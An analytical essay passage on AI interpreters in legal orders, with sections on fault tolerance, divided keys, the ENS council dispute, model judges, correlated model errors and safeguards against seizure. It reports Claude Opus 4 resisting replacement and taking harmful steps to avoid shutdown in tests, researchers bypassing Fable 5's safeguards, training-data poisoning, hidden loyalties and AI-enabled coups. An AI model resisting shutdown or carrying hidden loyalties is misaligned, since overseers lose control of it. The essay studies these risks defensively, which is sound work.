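Raft's guarantees hold only under "non-Byzantine" conditions, in which servers may stop and the network may lose, delay or repeat messages, but every running server follows the rules. A single server under an intruder's control can break the system. Suppose A and E both stand in term 8, with B voting for A and D for E. If C is compromised and votes for both, each candidate counts three votes, including its own, and becomes leader.

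Byzantine fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working correctly when some of its servers send false or contradictory messages. If messages can also be delayed for an unknown time, tolerating *f* such servers requires at least 3*f* + 1 servers in total. The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

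Any two groups of servers large enough to act must have at least one honest server in common. If *f* of the *n* servers are dishonest, those *f* may never answer, so the system must be able to act on *n* − *f* replies. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* servers. Up to *f* of the shared servers may be dishonest and may have told each group something different, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, which makes *n* at least 3*f* + 1.

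| Faulty servers to tolerate | Total needed if they only stop | Total needed if they may be dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

With seven servers, for example, each decision needs five. Any two sets of five share at least three servers, and at most two of those can be dishonest.

The formula gives the number of dishonest servers a system can survive, but not how likely it is to face that many. If all seven servers run the same program, one flaw may let an intruder take over the whole group. Adding identical servers does little to reduce that risk, but using different software, owners and administrators probably helps.

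### Sharing a key among several people

A single signing key, like the Great Seal in the regency crisis of 1788 to 1789, gives its holder too much power. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the signing power among *n* people, any *k* of whom can sign together. In a threshold signature scheme, each person holds a share of one key, and *k* shares produce a single ordinary signature. In a multisignature scheme, or multisig, each person has a separate key, and the software counts the signatures.

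Either way, *k* people acting together can seize the power to sign. Blocking every signature takes *n* − *k* + 1 people refusing, because that leaves fewer than *k* to sign.

| Scheme | People needed to seize power | People needed to block it | Keys that can be lost safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

With *n* keyholders, the number needed to seize control and the number needed to block action always add up to *n* + 1, so raising the first by one lowers the second by one. Moving from 5 of 9 to 7 of 9 protects against a corrupt majority of five or six, but three people can then stop everything if they resign in protest or lose their keys in the same fire. The higher threshold seems right for decisions that are hard to reverse, provided that somebody outside the nine can replace a missing keyholder. For an emergency stop, 5 of 9 is probably better.

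A threshold of half or less also lets separate groups sign contradictory orders, as two groups of four could under a 4-of-8 rule. This is tolerable only if the group has a single power, such as cancelling something, that cannot produce contradictory orders.

Keyholders who have been replaced may still be able to sign. If officials keep the same threshold key and hand out new shares, five former holders of a 5-of-9 key who kept their old shares could combine them to sign. To prevent this, officials have to create a new key and make the software refuse the old one.

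### The ENS security council

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people use a name such as nick.eth instead of a long address on the Ethereum blockchain. Its token holders govern it through a DAO, an organisation whose software carries out whatever its members approve, even if somebody has borrowed or bought the votes. ENS (2026) gives the example of Beanstalk, another blockchain project. In 2022 an attacker borrowed enough voting power, for the length of a single transaction, to take about $77 million from it.

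ENS had reason to fear something similar, because its treasury was growing while fewer members took part in votes. In December 2023 an attacker could have earned up to three times the cost of buying control, according to alextnetto.eth, in *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*, the proposal that created the council in July 2024. Approved proposals already had to wait two days before taking effect. Any four of the new council's eight members could cancel a proposal during those two days.

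The council cannot propose, amend or spend anything. The existing permission to cancel also allowed its holder to create new transactions, so ENS gave it to a small program that can only cancel, and put the council in charge of that program. The cardinals have to interpret the limits on their own powers during a papal vacancy, but the council's members can only use the program to cancel, however they interpret their mandate.

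A captured council could still do harm by canceling every proposal, including one to abolish it, as alextnetto.eth admitted. ENS therefore included a function that anyone could call after two years to remove the council's power to cancel proposals.

A later proposal by nick.eth, in *[EP 6.33] [Executable] Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*, also let the council disable compromised parts of the naming system, because a vote of the members would take at least nine days. These powers had no expiry date.

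### Who decides whether the council continues?

In June 2026 Katherine Wu, an executive at ENS Labs, the company that develops the service, proposed moving most of the DAO's money under the board of the ENS Foundation. ENS co-founder Nick Johnson supported her and activated the votes attached to his own tokens, about half of the votes then in use. According to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Delegates Call Foundation Proposal a Governance Attack as Johnson Self-Delegates*, council member Brantly Millegan threatened to prepare to cancel the plan if it passed mainly on votes from people close to ENS Labs. He also asked whether its supporters might delay the vote until the council's term ended on 24 July.

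The council could not extend its own term. DAO members backed a renewal in a preliminary vote, but the binding vote failed. On 30 June the count stood at 82% against, and Johnson alone had cast roughly 80% of the votes, as The Defiant reported in *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*. He said he wanted a council, but not with its current members.

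Voters elected a new council in July under a stricter mandate, with five signatures needed to cancel. Johnson won a seat and wrote the proposal that activated the council, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*. ENS announced the members' approval on 20 July, four days before the old term ended, to avoid a gap. The new term runs until 16 July 2028.

From 24 July anyone could remove the old council's power to cancel proposals, but it would not expire on its own. *[Draft] [Social] Proposal for a New Security Council* had promised that ENS would remove it, but it is unclear whether anyone has. The proposal that activated the new council did not transfer the emergency powers over the naming system, so the old members presumably kept those until a separate vote. ENS mentioned no cancelled proposal when it introduced the new council, and the old one may never have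 used its main power.

Johnson's defenders can argue that eight people should not overturn a completed vote just because they dislike the result, and that a majority of the council is a reasonable minimum for doing so. The critic who opened the forum thread *Discussion* objected that the change came in the middle of a dispute over the treasury and made the council less able to check the largest voter. The old rule let four of the eight members cancel a vote. The new rule requires five, so if Johnson refuses to sign, five of the other seven must agree.

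The critic has the stronger case on timing. The expiry date protected the DAO from a captured council, but it also gave the largest voter an easy way to remove an independent one. If Johnson had tried to abolish the council mid-term, four of its members could have cancelled the proposal, but at the end of the term he only had to vote against renewal. Staggered terms would have reduced this advantage because fewer seats would have depended on a single vote.

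### Agreeing on order and agreeing on meaning

The ENS software can count five signatures and enforce a two-day wait, but it cannot determine what counts as a governance attack. The original mandate covered proposals made "with malicious intent against the DAO longevity/sustainability". Millegan thought Wu's plan might qualify. In the thread *[6.45] Renewal of the Security Council*, Johnson argued that a properly approved proposal is not an attack unless it violates the ENS constitution.

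The new, more detailed mandate allows the council to cancel a transfer of "a significant portion of the treasury" to an account that is not accountable to the DAO, unless it is pay already authorised. If Wu's plan passed, the members would still have to decide whether the Foundation was accountable enough.

Raft's votes determine only which server leads and which command comes next in the log, not whether the command is lawful or wise. If a leader enters an order to double the harbour tolls, honest followers will store it and carry it out.

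A replacement leader in Raft is also interchangeable with the old one, because every server runs the same program and produces the same result from the same log. A new judge, however, can inherit every ruling of the last one and still read the next case differently. Five honest interpreters with identical records might split three to two on whether two sisters who share a flat for half of each year are one household or two, even if none of them is faulty. Byzantine fault tolerance normally assumes that honest servers give the same answer to the same input, so it cannot distinguish a dissenting opinion from a fault.

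## Keeping a legal order running after its AI interpreter is removed

A stand-in for an AI interpreter has a harder job than a replacement leader in Raft, because it has to decide what a rule means in cases nobody foresaw. No legal order has had to appoint such a stand-in yet. But researchers have tested AI models as judges, and in 2026 a government order took a widely used model out of service for nineteen days.

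### A sixty-day vacancy

Suppose a large region adopts the housing charter from the earlier example, and its software receives 10,000 questions a day. Existing rulings settle 97% of them. The other 300 are new, like the case of the two sisters who share a flat. One in ten of these is urgent, because someone would lose their home before a successor could rule.

The region then removes its interpreter and needs 60 days to install another. In that time the software settles 582,000 questions by itself. A stand-in issues 30 provisional rulings a day, or 1,800 in all, and 16,200 reserved questions wait for the successor.

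| Length of the vacancy | Provisional and reserved, if 10% are urgent | Provisional and reserved, if 30% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days, like the papal vacancy of 2025 | 510 and 4,590 | 1,530 and 3,570 |
| 60 days | 1,800 and 16,200 | 5,400 and 12,600 |
| 541 days, like Belgium after its 2010 election | 16,230 and 146,070 | 48,690 and 113,610 |

Tripling the share of questions classed as urgent produces as many provisional rulings as tripling the length of the vacancy, and is much easier to do unnoticed. The charter could tie urgency to something outsiders can check, such as an eviction date. It could also cap the stand-in at 30 rulings a day, but then a family facing eviction would have to wait if the cap had already been reached.

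These figures are upper limits because they are calculated as if every new question were different. Once the stand-in has ruled on the sisters, the next pair in their position has a provisional answer. A single interpretation by the successor might also settle hundreds of the waiting questions.

Even so, the queue could outlast the vacancy by months. Suppose people check every ruling the successor makes and can check 400 a day. New questions take up 300 of those checks, leaving 100 a day for the 16,200 reserved questions and the 1,800 provisional rulings that must be confirmed or rejected. Clearing them would take 180 days. An AI successor could probably draft every answer within hours, but issuing them that quickly would mean nobody had checked them, and the region has just removed an interpreter it did not trust.

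### Settled rulings and a freeze

The region can cover the gap in five ways, and will probably need more than one of them.

| Arrangement | What it can handle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower systems apply settled rulings only | The 97% of questions with a known answer | Somebody must decide which questions are settled |
| A freeze on new questions | Questions that can wait | Somebody bears the cost of waiting |
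| An archived version of the interpreter | Urgent questions | It may share the fault that led to the removal |
| A panel of different models | Urgent questions | The models may make the same mistakes |
| Human judges | Urgent questions, and checks on the models | They are slow, and often disagree |

Applying settled rulings and freezing everything else needs no new interpreter, so a usurper has little to capture. But every frozen case still has a result. If the software pays nothing while a question is unresolved, the applicants bear the cost, and if it pays the full claim, the region may never recover the money.

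The software could pay the part that nobody disputes. If the sisters would get €600 a month as one household and €900 as two, it can pay €600 now and let the successor decide on the other €300. This doesn't work for all-or-nothing questions, such as whether a man living on a boat has a household at all. The region should choose defaults for those questions in advance, since an official who picks one during the vacancy has in effect answered the question.

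The software can also mistake new questions for settled ones. Suppose it treats 9,700 questions a day as settled, but 1% of them are new. It would then answer 97 new questions a day, or 5,820 over the vacancy, which is more than three times the number of provisional rulings. The software would be interpreting the law without anyone intending it to, and nobody would mark these answers as provisional or send them to the successor.

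AI developers face a similar problem with classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests to a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The region could be similarly cautious and send doubtful cases to the queue. But wrongly diverting even 2% of the settled questions would add 11,640 to the queue, making it more than two thirds longer.

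No setting of the classifier helps the 30 people a day who need an answer now.

### How models behave as judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The federal judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students had resembled the model. Rewriting the prompts did not make the model behave more like a judge.

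Later tests also found models more uniform than people. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises a 2026 lecture in which Posner described a problem about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, whereas the models applied the rules consistently and without error. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

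A model that answers one wording of a question consistently can still change its answer when somebody rephrases it. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes a test in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios. He found the models unreliable, in ways that differed between models. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), likewise found that models' answers to constitutional questions depended heavily on the prompt and on the counterarguments the models received.

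These findings can probably both be right. Choice-of-law rules often give a definite answer, but a dispute over the meaning of "household" may not have one. A stand-in would mostly get disputes over meaning, so whoever words the question could influence the ruling. The region could put each urgent question to the model in twenty wordings and treat it as unresolved if the answers differ. This would take only 600 runs a day, but someone would have to check that all twenty wordings mean the same thing.

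The parties' arguments may also sway a model acting as judge too easily. A good judge can change her mind but does not simply side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on fifteen appeals that had split human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The models acted as judges and received arguments from stronger and weaker model advocates. Suttle and Lillis suggest that models may be easier to persuade about unfamiliar legal systems. A regional housing charter would be less familiar to most models than Irish law, which could help a property company, since it can afford a better advocate than two sisters can.

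A preference for precedent suits an interim authority fairly well, since its job is to leave things mostly as they were. But if the region removed its interpreter for misreading the charter, the precedents include those misreadings, and a stand-in that follows them would repeat the errors in new cases. The region therefore has to tell the stand-in which past rulings are in doubt, and doing so requires it to interpret the charter.

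### Bringing back an earlier version

An archived version of the interpreter needs no new training, and residents already know roughly how it reads the charter. *AGI and Lock-in* describes the option of consulting a fully reset copy, which has had no chance to drift from its original values.

Resetting the interpreter to an earlier copy works if the fault arose while it was in office. Suppose the region let it learn from complaints, and landlords complained much more often than tenants. After three years it reads "household" too narrowly, but a copy made before the first complaint does not. If the original training already favoured landlords, every copy has the same bias, so a reset would not remove it.

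Majority votes among copies of the system, another option in the paper, have the same limit. They can remove drift that is effectively random, because the copies err in different directions. But if all the copies favour landlords, the vote will too. Strong disagreement between a system and a less informed version of itself can alert the institution that something has changed, but only if one of the versions lacks the fault.

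Engineers could estimate the fault's age by giving archived versions of the interpreter the cases that led to its removal. If a version from two years ago produces the same disputed answers, the fault is at least two years old. Different answers suggest that the version predates the fault, but the fault could still affect cases outside the test.

The archived version would also have to learn the rulings issued since its date, or it would contradict settled law. But those rulings may carry the fault, so engineers should run the test both with and without them. If the disputed answers return even without them, the engineers should keep looking for an older version.

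### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it turned off both models for everyone.

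Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute to find out when it would stop. The model answered just before 9.58 p.m., and a minute later the script received an error message with an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Anthropic's other models had stayed available, so customers had a stand-in immediately. But a program written to use Fable 5 could fail, as Willison's did, until its owner changed it, so a legal order would need software that switches models by itself.

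The stand-in, Opus 4.8, had the same alleged fault as Fable 5. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and rival models and found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

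These were the company's own tests, and it used them to argue that the behaviour was harmless. The same result would be a problem for a legal order either way, because the region would have replaced one faulty interpreter with another if the fault was serious, or opened a vacancy needlessly if it was trivial. Testing the likely stand-ins before the removal would show in time whether they share the fault, unless the danger is too immediate to wait.

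Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted its controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic had added a classifier, which the company said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so the model that stood in for Fable 5 continued to handle some requests after Fable 5 returned.

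Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the benchmark group BridgeMind reran its tests and found that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified those figures. Still, an interpreter that returns from suspension may have changed while keeping the same name, so the region should ask it a fixed set of old questions and compare its answers with the earlier ones before restoring its powers.

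The suspension also shows a risk in choosing a panel of models from one country. If a region outside the United States relied on five models from five American developers, the models' mistakes might be fairly independent, but a single order from Washington could still turn off all five at once.

### Keeping old models

A region can bring back an old version only if somebody has kept it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went further than anything he had seen from other AI developers.

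A model can answer questions only if someone runs its stored weights. Anthropic reports that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it does not promise to keep them all running. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model, and others can request access through the API.

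A legal order would need more than either promise, because its charter may outlast the developer and a vacancy may begin without notice. The legal order could keep one archived version running at low capacity and insist on holding its own copy of the weights. The developer would have good reason to refuse to provide that copy, since anyone who stole it would have the developer's product.

### Five models and one shared mistake

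A panel of different models avoids relying on one version's history. Suppose every question has a right and a wrong answer, and each of five models picks the wrong one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of the panel is wrong in about 0.86% of cases. Over 1,800 provisional rulings, the panel would make about 15 mistakes, compared with 180 for a single model.

If half of each model's mistakes come from a fault they all share, all five are wrong together in 5% of cases. In the remaining 95%, each model is wrong about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%, and the majority is wrong in about 0.13% of those cases. The panel's total error rate is then about 5.1%, or 92 mistaken rulings.

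| Models on the panel | Wrong majority if mistakes are independent | Wrong majority if half of each model's mistakes are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Adding models hardly helps when they share a fault, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that every model makes. Even if only a tenth of each model's mistakes were shared by all of them, a panel of five would err in about 1.6% of cases, nearly twice the rate if their mistakes were independent.

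The share of one half is only an illustration, but real models do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

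This measure records whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong on the same question, so it does not directly give the share of common mistakes. Multiple-choice tests also differ greatly from interpreting a charter. Still, models from the same developer agreed more in their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A panel of the five best models could therefore be less independent than a panel of five mediocre ones.

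Models may be similar even when they come from different developers. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The region would have to measure how often candidate models agree on its own past cases before appointing a panel.

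Someone who gets a bad answer from one model may also gain little by asking another. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Part of the difference presumably arose because the models correctly ranked some poorly matched applicants low.

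### Where to use human judges

Letting the panel decide when it agrees and sending split votes to people would catch almost none of the mistakes in the example, because the shared fault leads the models to agree on wrong answers. The five models would disagree in about 22% of cases, or seven of the 30 urgent questions a day. The majority is wrong in only about 0.6% of those cases, compared with about 6.5% of unanimous ones. Even if the human reviewers were perfect judges, they would correct only about two of the 92 mistaken rulings.

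Real models will not share faults this neatly, and a split vote may still show that a question is hard. But people should also review a random sample of the unanimous rulings, deciding each case themselves before they see the panel's answer.

People could instead decide every urgent question themselves. If three judges spend two hours on each of the day's 30, the work takes 180 hours a day. That requires 30 judges working six hours each, and a large region could probably find that many for two months. Deciding all 300 of the day's new questions would require 300 judges, working every day of the week.

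Human judges would disagree with one another more than models do, and some would be swayed by a sympathetic applicant. But their mistakes are less likely to match the removed interpreter's. They can also question the parties and explain their rulings to the successor, who needs reliable reasons to decide whether to confirm each one. Posner doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its decision, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

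This advantage is smaller than it appears. Posner also describes a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they reach them. He prefers people in close cases for a different reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." An unsuccessful applicant can criticise a named judge and demand that the region replace him, but has nobody to hold responsible when a panel of models decides.

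The best arrangement for the region is probably to let software apply settled rulings, freeze whatever can wait, and have human judges sign the urgent rulings. Models could prepare the files and draft arguments for both sides. The archived version of the interpreter could explain what its past readings covered, without deciding anything.

### Five routes to seizure

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They warned about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. In a machine-administered order, a vacancy would be a good time to set up any of these arrangements, because no interpreter would be in place to declare them unlawful.

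| Route | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonging the gap | New supervisors by lot every 30 days, and a reserve successor who takes over on day 90 | Supervisors keep having to learn the job, and the reserve may be second best |
| Picking the stand-in | A ranked list that the region draws up before any removal | The list may be out of date or include a model with the same fault |
| Holding the keys | A divided key that can sign only provisional rulings | A few holders who refuse to sign can block urgent rulings |
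| Editing the text or records | Copies with independent bodies, and software that rejects any altered version | Nobody can correct a genuine error until the successor arrives |
| Training the successor | A developer with no part in the interim, and outside tests | A slower and more expensive appointment |

**Prolonging the gap.** The stand-in's supervisors influence 30 rulings a day for as long as the vacancy lasts, which gives them a reason to prolong it. The region could punish delay by narrowing the definition of "urgent" after 60 days, from a tenth of new questions to a fiftieth. That would leave six rulings a day, but it would also deny answers to 24 people a day who had no part in the delay. Replacing the supervisors would instead penalize the people who can end the vacancy. Having a reserve successor also makes it less useful to block an appointment, unless the people blocking it prefer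 the reserve.

An official who can test several models before choosing a stand-in for the removed interpreter can keep going until one gives the answer he wants. Suppose he tries ten models with twenty wordings each, and every attempt has an independent 2% chance of approving his plan to double the harbour tolls. He then has a 98% chance of getting at least one approval. Correlated mistakes would lower that figure. If he got a single approval, he could publish it and hide the other 199 answers. The region should fix the model and the wordings before anyone asks the question, and publish every answer.

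A model is also a poor judge of which other model should stand in. Kim and colleagues had individual models grade others and found that each one overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. Some graders especially inflated the scores of models from their own developer.

The region must make its software reject the old interpreter's key from the moment of removal, for instance with a fencing token. It must also divide the stand-in's key among several people, and it should limit what that key can do. The software could put an expiry date on everything the stand-in signs and require the successor's key to confirm it, so that the keyholders could not make a ruling permanent even if they all agreed to. But if the successor arrived late, people could lose a home or an income because a ruling had expired.

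**Editing the text or records.** A usurper could also change what the next interpreter will read, without trying to take the interpreter's seat. McMullan and Frazier point out that AI constitutions are written in ordinary English, so a politician's staff can edit one without a technical expert, and that changes to the text affect everything a future model learns. They are writing about open attempts at regulation, but a secret edit during a vacancy would have the same effect.

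Independent copies make such an edit easy to detect, since anyone can compare them. The case records are harder to protect because they grow by 10,000 entries a day and contain details of people's finances and families. Each outside body that holds a full copy could leak it. The region could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. That would reveal tampering without exposing the files, but it could not restore a deleted entry.

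**Training the successor.** This route most resembles that of the Tibetan regents, who helped choose and educate the rulers they stood in for. If the interim authority trains the next interpreter on its own provisional rulings, the successor will tend to confirm them, even if the authority doesn't intend this. In the panel example, 90 of the 92 mistaken rulings came from the shared fault, and a successor with that fault would confirm all 90.

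Outsiders could try to influence the training too. A speaker at Harvard Law School cited work by Google researchers finding that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60, by buying expired web domains or editing Wikipedia. A hidden loyalty would probably be harder to find than a false fact, because its makers could train the model to behave normally in tests.

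The removed interpreter might have preferences about its successor. Anthropic interviews its models when it retires them and records what they say about future models, without promising to act on it. Anthropic also reports that, in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, particularly by a model that did not share its values. When it had no other option, it sometimes took harmful steps to avoid being shut down. The people choosing a successor could usefully ask the old interpreter which questions it found hardest. They should treat its answers as evidence and keep it away from the successor's training.

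The region could avoid much of this by training and testing a successor before it removes an interpreter. The interim authority would then have no part in that work, and the vacancy might last hours instead of 60 days. But the developer of the waiting successor would profit from a removal, so that developer should have no part in investigating the interpreter or deciding whether to remove it.
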